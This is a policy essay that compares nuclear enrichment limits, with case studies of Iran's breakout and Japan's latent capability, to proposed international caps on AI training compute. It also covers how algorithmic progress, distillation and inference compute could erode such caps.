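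Many new reactor designs use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), usually enriched to between 10% and 20%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), including Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that a country could use such fuel in a bomb without enriching it further. They estimated that a practical weapon becomes possible above about 12%, and warned that a single reactor might contain enough fuel for one. The American government was funding more than ten reactor designs that would each need between several hundred and many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

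The physics of a bomb had not changed since Hafstad's memorandum, but reactors would use far more of the fuel, and computer tools for designing weapons had spread around the world. Kemp and colleagues therefore recommended a new study by the American weapons laboratories, which they expected to lead to an enrichment limit of 10 to 12% for power reactors. If companies kept using large quantities of fuel above that limit, Kemp and colleagues wanted it guarded as strictly as bomb material.

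In an open letter, the American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It also objected to the United States changing the boundary alone, because governments had agreed on it through the IAEA. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that three of the original authors answered in January 2025 that the existing rules came from a time when reactors used only small quantities of HALEU. This is a good answer to the point about the safety record, because that record can't show how well inspectors would protect much larger amounts. But it doesn't solve the problem of getting other countries to accept a lower limit.

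Cosgrove and Read (2024) gave a more technical reply in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They thought the *Science* paper had used a simple formula outside the range physicists developed it for, and they knew of no weapons laboratory that had tested such a bomb. They also thought the paper understated the drawbacks of a lower limit. The smallest reactors lose too many neutrons to work at 10%, and fast reactors, which don't slow their neutrons down, need more than 12%. Designers of these reactors might use plutonium instead, which could be worse for security. Cosgrove and Read supported a new study but not the presumption that it should lead to a lower limit.

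The physicist John Holdren takes a similar view of the risk in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calling a bomb made from uranium enriched to 20% theoretically possible but "hardly practical" because it would need so much material. Outsiders can't settle the question, since the best evidence is classified. In January 2025 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, said it was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies (NNSA, 2025).

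Companies are meanwhile moving closer to the 20% limit. In November 2026 Urenco USA announced the first commercial production in the Western world of LEU+, fuel enriched slightly above the usual 5%, at a plant licensed to enrich up to 10% (World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026)). This fuel would be lawful even under the limit proposed in *Science*. Two months earlier the reactor company Antares had signed a contract for HALEU, with deliveries due to begin by the end of the decade (World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026)). Most designers prefer 19.75%, just under the current limit. As companies build reactors around that figure, lowering the limit becomes more expensive, and an AI limit could become hard to lower for the same reason.

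### Better centrifuges at the same purity

Even if everyone agreed on a purity limit, the time needed to get from there to a bomb would depend on the centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) puts Iran's first model, the IR-1, at about 0.8 SWU a year, the IR-2m at 4 to 5 and the IR-6 at 6 to 10. The top of the IR-6 range comes from Iranian claims. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* gives about 5.25 as a more realistic figure, and the physicist Rob Goldston gets almost the same figure from inspection data, which imply 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175 machines. Holdren gives 50 SWU for a modern commercial centrifuge.

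The table applies these figures to the Iran deal's worked example. In every row, the country has the permitted 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67% and needs another 4,415 SWU for one bomb.

| Centrifuge | SWU a year per machine | Breakout time with 5,060 machines | Machines that would leave a 12-month breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 | 11.6 months | 4,900 |
| IR-2m | 4.5 | 2.3 months | 980 |
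| IR-6 | 5.2 | 2 months | 850 |
| Commercial model | 50 | 6 days | 88 |

The limits on purity, stock and number of machines are the same in all four rows, yet the warning time falls from almost a year to less than a week. The Iran deal prevented this by restricting Iran to IR-1s, but only as long as Iran complied. By early 2025 Iran was enriching uranium at its declared sites with machines more advanced than IR-1s, and Iran Watch points out that nobody can take back what Iran's engineers have learned.

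Better chips would affect a compute cap in much the same way. They don't change what a system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do, but they let more people reach that total, more quickly and with less equipment. Better training methods are a different problem because they make a system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable. The nuclear equivalent would be a series of discoveries that let countries make bombs from less uranium each year. Bomb designers have reduced the amount needed to some extent, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows whether AI training has a minimum that would be useful for setting a cap, or how far above it today's methods are.

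### How better training methods weaken a cap

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After five years, the same capability would need 1/243 as much compute, so the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to hold capability constant. If the cap stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could then lawfully train a system that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, more than double Aguirre's cap.

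The next table shows how much the result depends on the rate of progress. The last column gives how long 16 H100s at full speed would take to reach the new cap. They would need almost 20 years to reach the original cap.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction over five years | Cap after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32-fold | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| Threefold | 243-fold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 30 days |
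| Fourfold | 1,024-fold | 1 × 10²² FLOP | 7 days |

Regulators who lowered the cap to keep its meaning would therefore have to look for much smaller sites, which satellites are likely to miss.

These rates are easy to confuse with a much faster estimate from September 2026. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that less than 18 months later a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question, or 750 times less.

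Chips have become cheaper and competition can force companies to cut their prices, so falling prices do not measure algorithmic progress alone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices have fallen five- to tenfold a year because of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. The figures also measure the cost of running a model, while a cap limits the compute used to train it. If a company trains a small model for longer than usual to make it cheap to run, the price falls even though training compute has gone up.

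Estimates of the price trend also vary widely. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) followed posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given quality roughly halved each year. The estimates differ partly because Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu tracked the whole market. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's yearly rate by a factor of about 1.6. If regulators mistook the 13-fold figure for algorithmic progress, they would lower a 10²⁵ FLOP cap about 370,000-fold in five years, to a level that 16 H100s could reach in half an hour.

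### Ways around a cap on training

A developer can also get more from a model by using more computation when it runs. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best result. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. Customers are buying more computation for each task, and none of it counts toward a training cap.

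Answering a question takes far less computation than training the model. A model takes roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning from a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training that model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example, enough for 600 million such answers. A developer could use a thousand times more computation on a hard problem and stay far below the training total. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would also limit how fast models run, which partly addresses this problem. But at Aguirre's limit, the same model could in principle still produce 50 million tokens a second.

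Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's worked answers, is another way around a cap. The small model needs far less computation than it would to reach the same level alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek improved several small open-weight models at mathematics and coding using about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens of such examples takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly three hours on 16 H100s. That is far below even the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

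Aguirre's accounting rule, which adds the large model's compute to the small one's total, closes this gap in principle. But inspectors would have to establish where the training data came from, and text carries no reliable mark of which model wrote it. The rule would also be hard to apply to people who download a model and train it at home on another model's answers without reporting it.

Open-weight models would limit what regulators could achieve by lowering a cap. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. If governments lowered the cap in the fifth year of a treaty, everyone would still have the open models released in the fourth. People could keep improving them, run them for longer and use them to teach other models. A register of specialised AI chips would not cover consumer cards, which Koopmanschap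 and Barten leave out of their analysis.

Governments can take back uranium, but no government could confirm that a country had deleted its last copy of an AI model. After the United States changed its policy in 1978, research reactors around the world began to replace their weapons-grade fuel, and a country counts as cleared once it has less than a kilogram of it left.

### Limits that move

The most direct remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. Aguirre makes his caps adjustable, but he accepts in *Keep the Future Human* that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate risk or capability directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a new law.

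The panel would need a way to choose the new figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This is easier than testing whether a model is dangerous, because the panel only has to compare models with each other. But Zhu's results show that such comparisons can depend heavily on which benchmarks the panel trusts, so the panel would need private tests and a safety margin. If it met every two years and methods improved threefold a year, the cap would be nine times too high by the next meeting unless the panel had set it low enough at the start.

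The nuclear record on moving limits is discouraging. The United States dropped its 20% limit on fuel exports within four years, when it hindered sales. The programme to replace weapons-grade fuel began in 1978, and as of 2016 governments planned to finish it in 2035. An AI cap would have to be tightened much faster, because if progress is threefold each year, a delay of even five years would leave the cap 243 times too high. Negotiators could make the cap fall automatically each year unless the parties agreed to stop it. To keep the cap from falling, companies would then have to persuade governments to act, rather than just to wait.

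The treaty's inspectors could test whether the adjustments were working by employing a team to train, each year, the best model it could under the current cap. If the models' scores on a fixed set of secret tests rose from year to year, the cap would be falling too slowly. The team would have to be as skilled as the best developers, or it would miss the most effective training methods.

### Slowing research and limiting chips

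Governments could instead try to slow the improvement itself. Scher and colleagues propose banning research into more efficient training. A milder rule would allow the research but forbid publication. New methods would then spread more slowly, though a company that found one would keep improving its own models. The expert panel would also be unable to tell how far to lower the cap unless companies had to report their methods in confidence.

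The nuclear counterparts are secrecy about weapons and the Iran deal's restrictions on advanced centrifuges. While in force, the restrictions seem to have slowed Iran's deployment of better machines. A 2022 study described by JNS found a three-year lull after the deal, followed by rapid acceleration. By the time of the study, the delay had largely gone. The study estimated that a renewed deal would give only five to six months of warning unless Iran destroyed its advanced machines. An AI research ban might be even harder to restore once it broke down, because people could copy the new methods as easily as the models.

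Secrecy also makes a limit harder to debate, as the argument over HALEU shows. The public still doesn't know why American regulators exempted uranium enriched below 20% from their strictest rules, because the details are classified. Scientists who think the line is too high and their critics both have to argue from incomplete evidence.

If a research ban works, the compute needed to reach a fixed test score should stop falling threefold a year. Inspectors could check this using the models that companies declare, but a secret project might still be reducing the compute it needs. Inspectors would learn more about whether the ban was working if they regularly found banned research early, through staff who reported it.

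A cap on the total number of chips is the closest equivalent to the limit on Iran's centrifuges. It would restrict training, distilling and running models, as well as the experiments that researchers need to find better methods. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Al Ramiah and Scher and their colleagues include caps on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would remain possible even if a violation came to require far less compute. Secret chip factories might eventually become feasible, since a violator could make do with simpler chips, but they would still be easier to find than a small data centre.

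A chip cap would also lose its meaning if methods kept improving. If they improve threefold each year, cutting the number of chips tenfold offsets only about two years of progress (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1), plus whatever time is gained because the chip shortage slows research. The cap would also have to limit total computing speed instead of the number of chips, or owners could replace old chips with faster ones, as Iran could have multiplied its capacity by replacing IR-1 centrifuges with IR-6s. Inspectors could check whether factory output matched the chips they found in data centres. They would also need evidence that the best permitted systems were improving more slowly than before, because they couldn't tell from an accurate chip count how much a violator could do with the chips.

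## Why Japan and other threshold states have not built the bomb

A limit is easier to keep if the countries that could cross it don't want to. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, quotes him in Asterisk and explains why the pattern didn't last. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and about two dozen others keep some ability to build them. Japan is probably the most capable of these.

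### How close Japan is to a bomb

Japan has plants for both routes to a bomb, enriched uranium and plutonium, at Rokkasho in the north of its main island. The enrichment plant opened in 1992, stopped in 2017 and restarted in August 2023. Its capacity is now 112,500 separative work units (SWU) a year, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. In October 2025 the plant was preparing to use its first delivery of natural uranium since 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Enrichment plant in Rokkasho prepares to resume operations* (2025). The operator hopes to reach 450,000 SWU a year by 2029.

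This plant is small for a power industry. It could fuel about one large reactor, and Japan still imports most of its enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. But it has about 25 times the capacity that the 2015 deal left Iran. Starting from natural uranium, it could in principle do the 5,360 SWU needed for one bomb in 17 days. At 450,000 SWU a year, it would need just over four days. These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades, and inspectors would probably notice.

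Japan also owns a large stock of plutonium that French, British and Japanese plants have separated from its spent fuel. The table gives the amounts at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), by Japan's Cabinet Office. The last column divides them by eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA assumes a first bomb needs.

| Where Japan's plutonium is | Tonnes | Bombs' worth |
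|---|---|---|
| Britain | 21.7 | 2,700 |
| France | 12.8 | 1,600 |
| Japan | 9.9 | 1,240 |
| Total | 44.4 | 5,550 |

Japan couldn't use most of this plutonium quickly. More than three-quarters of it is abroad, and nearly all of the rest is mixed with uranium as powder or finished reactor fuel. Chemists would have to separate the plutonium again and turn it into metal, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks in a country that had prepared. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan is made up of the isotopes that fission most easily, compared with more than 90% in weapons-grade material. This makes a bomb harder to design, though the American government has long said it is possible.

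Japan's plutonium stock may soon grow. Construction of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, but the operator has postponed completion 27 times, according to Nation Thailand's *N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant in Northeastern Japan Shown to Press*. The operator now expects to finish by March 2027 and to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the following year. By the year starting in April 2030, the plant should be able to separate 3.2 tonnes a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

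Japan's official policy since 2018 has been to reduce its plutonium stock. But its reactors are due to use only about 0.7 tonnes in each of the next two financial years and none the year after. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) therefore expects the total to fall to 43.6 tonnes by March 2028 and then rise to as much as 45 tonnes a year later.

A state that has the material still needs time to build a weapon. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could make at least a crude bomb within a year. Some other analysts estimated less than six months and others two years, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in his book chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

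Japan's case suggests that a permitted level doesn't always need a long margin of time. Japan could finish the enrichment step in weeks, whereas American negotiators wanted Iran to need a year. No agreement limits Japan's centrifuges or stocks, yet in June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Other governments tolerate the short breakout time because they don't expect Japan to build a bomb.

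### Why Japan has stayed below the line

Japanese leaders considered a bomb. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador privately that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others had them. The following January, President Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. In December 1967, Sato announced what became the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. He soon made clear that Japan would combine this policy with reliance on American nuclear protection.

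Around the same time, a group of scholars was secretly studying the question for the Cabinet's intelligence office. They finished reports in 1968 and 1970, which stayed secret until the *Asahi Shimbun* revealed them in 1994. The scholars advised against building the bomb. They thought Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily but would find it very expensive to build a force that could survive an attack. Japan's people and industry were crowded into a few cities, so it would lose far more than China or the Soviet Union in a nuclear exchange. They also expected a Japanese bomb to alarm the neighbours, anger Washington and divide the public.

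A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper concluded that Japan should do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical means to make them. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976.

Most of these reasons depend on circumstances that could change. If the United States withdrew its protection, the scholars' calculation would change too. Japanese public opposition has been more durable because it grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A 1955 law also restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, so a government that wanted a bomb would have to persuade parliament to change it or break it in secret.

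Nuclear power gives Japan another reason to follow the rules. Japan imports its uranium under agreements that require peaceful use, and its suppliers could stop selling to it if it built a bomb. Only 15 of its 54 reactors have restarted since the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but the government wants more of them running during the present oil crisis (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, Associated Press).

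The electricity comes from the reactors, however, and Japan could run them on imported fuel. In 2025 it separated no plutonium and used none in its reactors. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is useful to power companies mainly because it gives them somewhere to send spent fuel. At three power stations the storage pools will be full within five years. Kansai Electric won local consent to keep running three reactors that are more than 40 years old after it revised its plans for moving spent fuel. Those plans assumed that Rokkasho would open. So Japan has ordinary commercial reasons for plants that also bring it close to a bomb, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the 1969 idea still matters.

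### The debate over the three principles

Before taking office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi argued for changing the third principle, which bars nuclear weapons from entering Japan. A photograph in *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026) shows survivors of the atomic bombings and other groups rallying outside parliament against her views in November 2025. In June 2026 her coalition partner called for a "realistic review" of the same principle. In October she told parliament that her government still upheld all three principles but that there was room to discuss the wording, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (Xinhua, 2026), citing the *Nikkei*.

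By November the government was leaning towards keeping the non-nuclear principles but adding an exception to let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency (*Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies*, Jiji Press, 2026). The idea comes from Katsuya Okada, foreign minister in a government of a different party. He said in 2010 that if Japan's security depended on letting an American ship with nuclear weapons call at a port, the government of the day would have to decide and then justify its decision to the public. Ministers are also considering removing the principles from the preamble to Japan's arms export rules, though some members of the ruling party have doubts (*Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document*, Xinhua, 2026). The government plans to decide by the end of the year.

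None of these proposals would let Japan make a bomb. Allowing American nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency would tie it more closely to those weapons and, if anything, reduce its need for its own. The coalition's talks also cover nuclear-powered submarines, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026). The submarines could matter more for inspectors, because the standard IAEA agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from safeguards while the material is fueling a submarine.

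The debate shows how a political limit can weaken without any change in technology. Nobody has proposed abandoning the principles outright, but a new exception or a deleted sentence could make the next change easier to defend.

### What happened in other countries

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists every country that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium at some time between 1939 and 2012. Of these 31 countries, only ten went on to build nuclear weapons.

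The result depends on which countries count as able to build a bomb. Scott Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* describes several older attempts to measure this. One researcher looked for general industrial ability, such as making steel, nitric acid and cars, and concluded that 48 countries could have built a bomb in 1992. By a similar measure, Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Such measures make restraint look more common than it is, because they include countries that had no means of producing the nuclear material. Fuhrmann and Tkach avoid this mistake by counting facilities that can produce it, though they count a small laboratory the same as an industrial plant.

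Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, found 32 such countries. Ten built weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and only five had sought nothing but energy. Japan isn't among the five, presumably because of its past interest in a bomb. So most of the countries that stopped short of a bomb had at least considered building one, and some of them stopped under pressure or attack.

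Political scientists disagree about whether stopping just short of a bomb makes a country safer. Fuhrmann and Tkach compared countries with and without latent nuclear capability and found preliminary evidence that rivals were less likely to threaten or attack those with it. Mehta and Whitlark studied a wider range of outcomes, including diplomatic bargaining as well as military conflict, and found that latent capability "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

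Both findings could be partly right. A rival might avoid a border clash with a latent country and still impose sanctions on it, and only the second study would be likely to count the sanctions. Comparing countries is also difficult because they don't acquire enrichment plants at random. Whitlark and Mehta found that long rivalries, alliances and economic strength make a country more likely to get them, while its energy needs generally don't. A country with a dangerous rival will have more disputes whether or not it can enrich uranium, which would hide any deterrent effect. A rich country with a strong ally will have fewer, which could make enrichment look like a deterrent even if it isn't. Researchers can adjust for these differences, but with only about 30 countries to study, their results may depend heavily on the method they choose.

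Fuhrmann's later book offers an explanation that could reconcile them. He describes three ways in which a country without a bomb might deter an attack:

- It can threaten to build nuclear weapons if a rival provokes it. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince said that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.
- It can leave rivals to work out that it might build a bomb during a long war and then use it. This is how he thinks Japan's capability might restrain China or North Korea.
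- It can leave rivals unsure whether it already has one. American commanders worried about this before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, though they attacked anyway.

Nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly, deters attack only if rivals believe that the country won't build one if left alone. Otherwise they gain nothing by holding back and may prefer to strike early. Japan can give that reassurance much more easily than Iran, which hid plants from inspectors and later enriched uranium to 60%. A study that puts both countries in one category could find that latency deters attack, provokes it or has no clear effect, depending on the mix of cases.

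### Whether limits or allies deserve the credit

Robichaud gives four reasons why so few countries built the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that did without it, exporters and inspectors made it harder to build, governments threatened sanctions or force, and most countries came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. These reasons reinforced each other, so their effects are very hard to measure separately. Japan has American protection, strict inspections, a public opposed to the bomb and a great deal of trade to lose, so we cannot know whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been enough without the alliance.

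Alliances and limits also go together by design, because the United States often protected a country on condition that it gave up the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted to keep the option, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If members build fewer bombs than non-members, that could be because the treaty restrains them or because countries that wanted bombs stayed out.

South Korea is a useful comparison because its public is far less opposed to the bomb than Japan's. In many recent polls, around 70% or more of South Koreans have wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. The government began a weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up after the United States threatened the alliance. Under a 2015 agreement between the two countries, South Korea needs American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium, and then only to below 20%. Japan has had advance American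 consent to reprocess spent fuel since 1988. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and also approved nuclear-powered submarines. If South Korea gets enrichment and reprocessing plants and still builds no bomb, that would be evidence that the alliance does more to prevent a bomb than restricting the technology does.

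Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant and no formal defence treaty like Japan's. The United Arab Emirates promised in its 2009 agreement with Washington not to enrich or reprocess, but the Saudi government has long refused to do the same. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments announced that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. Whitlark and Mehta suggest that the Saudis use American fear of a Saudi bomb to bargain for help with civilian nuclear power. West Germany bargained similarly during the Cold War.

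Some countries stopped without a nuclear-armed protector. Argentina and Brazil both developed enrichment under military governments and suspected each other's intentions. As civilian governments took over and relations improved, they opened their plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. South Africa dismantled six bombs around the same time, as its government's fear of Soviet-backed forces in the region faded. These cases are encouraging for mutual inspection between rivals, but inspection confirmed each government's restraint more than it caused it, because each already felt less threatened.

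India did build the bomb. Canada had supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States with heavy water for the reactor, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the spent fuel in its own reprocessing plant and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. It called the test peaceful, and the test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never joined it. India openly tested weapons in 1998.

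India fought a war with China in 1962, China tested a bomb two years later, and no ally gave India a firm nuclear guarantee. The plants that made India's own test possible were much like those other countries used only for research and energy. After India's test, exporting countries agreed on tighter controls and the United States renewed its promises to allies. American intelligence analysts had thought ten more countries might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

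Alvin Chew of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University concludes in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) that reducing a country's desire for a bomb matters more than restricting its technology. The record mostly supports him, but technical limits are still useful. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned in 2004 that a country's intentions depend on its sense of security and can change rapidly. A long breakout time gives other governments a chance to respond to such a change.

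### Why AI developers would have more reason to go further

Japan already gets electricity from uranium enriched to the permitted level. Building a bomb would not add to that electricity, and it would put Japan's fuel supply and its alliance with the United States at risk. Japan therefore has little reason to build one unless its security collapses.

A company with human-level AI would be in almost the opposite position. A slightly better system could win customers from competitors, do more research and make the next system cheaper to build. Dickens expects companies to resist a pause hardest at about this point because of the profits. Governments would want each improvement too, so an AI limit would have to withstand repeated pressure to allow small improvements, each of which might look harmless.

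The alliance explanation doesn't transfer well to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because neither has a protector. Japan, South Korea or Britain might rent American models and rely on Washington to protect them from anyone else's, much as they rely on it now. During the Cold War the superpowers cooperated to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but at its end they still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. A ban on superintelligence would require today's leading powers to show the kind of restraint that protected allies have usually shown, and there are few examples of a leading power giving up something it thought decisive.

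Superintelligence differs from the bomb in a way that could help. A bomb doesn't escape its owner's control in the way that many researchers fear a superintelligent system might. Suppose a government would gain G from a superintelligence it could control and lose L if it lost control, both compared with staying at human level. If it thinks the chance of keeping control is p, and its rival has stopped, crossing the line is worthwhile only if:

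pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If losing control would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the government should cross only if it is more than 91% sure of keeping control. A government that took the danger seriously might stop out of self-interest, even without an ally or an inspector to restrain it.

The answer can change if the rival is going ahead. Holding back then no longer avoids the danger, and the government may end up living under a superintelligence that its rival controls, a loss we can call D. If the two projects are equally likely to keep control, succeed or fail independently, and would cancel each other out if both succeeded, crossing is worthwhile when p > 1 − D/L. For example, if living under the rival's system would be half as bad as a loss of control, the government would need to be more than 50% sure of keeping control, compared with 91% when its rival had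 stopped.

The figures are invented, but the example helps explain why inspection and beliefs about danger depend on each other. Governments that think superintelligence is easy to control will want to cross the limit whatever inspectors report. Those that think it is very dangerous may still cross if they can't verify that their rival has stopped.

The history of biological weapons is a warning that one state's restraint does not guarantee another's. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because they were hard to control and it had nuclear weapons to rely on instead. The 1972 treaty banning them had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining.

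### What would show that developers will stop

A company's promise to stop later is weak evidence, because the company gives up nothing by making it. A pause is also weak evidence if the company lacks the chips or the ideas to continue. For the same reason, Perkovich distrusted Iran's offer to suspend work it wasn't yet ready to do.

A company would give stronger evidence of restraint if it had the chips and a tested method for building a much more capable system but left them unused for a year while a competitor caught up. Outsiders would need enough access to confirm that it could have built the system. They could also check whether it had moved the chips to other work or kept a team ready to start at once. Investors' reactions would be informative too, because if directors lost their jobs for stopping, others would be less willing to stop.

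The clearest sign for governments would be a binding limit below what their own companies could already build, with the rival's inspectors allowed in. Under a limit well above current systems, nobody has to give up anything yet. If the United States and China accepted even a modest cap that stopped a planned training run, other governments could watch what happened next. They would learn the most when one side suspected the other of cheating. If the suspicious side asked for an inspection and kept to the cap in the meantime, that would be good evidence that the limit could hold despite distrust.

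If AI companies with lawful human-level systems spent heavily to get the limit raised, or split large projects into pieces just small enough to be legal, governments should expect them to exceed the limit as soon as enforcement weakened.

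## How Iran's limit broke down and what enforcement achieved

Iran kept to the 3.67% limit for about three and a half years, then abandoned it in stages after the United States left the deal. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that month, and inspectors have not seen the uranium since.

### From 3.67% to 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and began restoring sanctions. He called the expiry dates of the deal's limits "totally unacceptable" but, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018), did not claim that Iran had violated the terms. Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, confirmed the same week that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

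European governments tried to preserve the deal, and Iran stayed within its limits for another year before breaking them one at a time.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stock limit and enriched to about 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Stopped observing the limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
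| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |

Iran's early breaches were small, and it kept enrichment at about 4.5% for eighteen months. Much larger breaches followed attacks on the programme. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and would restrict inspections unless other governments eased sanctions. In April 2021 Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

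By November 2024 the breakout time had fallen from more than a year to a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 275 in February 2025 and 440.9 in mid-June. The June stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA assumes a first bomb needs.

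### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

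Britain, France and Germany then used the deal's procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions. From 28 September 2025, the Security Council's resolutions of 2006 to 2010 applied again. These order Iran to suspend all enrichment, so the legal limit fell from 3.67% to zero while inspectors couldn't enter any of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran considers the resolutions void.

Earlier that month, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on steps towards normal inspections. Iran ended the agreement ten weeks later, on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. By late February 2026, Iran had given inspectors access at least once to every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but to none of the bombed sites.

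### War and an unfinished agreement

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended talks between Iran and the United States on 26 February 2026, and experts were due to continue the talks in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the attackers also hit nuclear facilities during the war.

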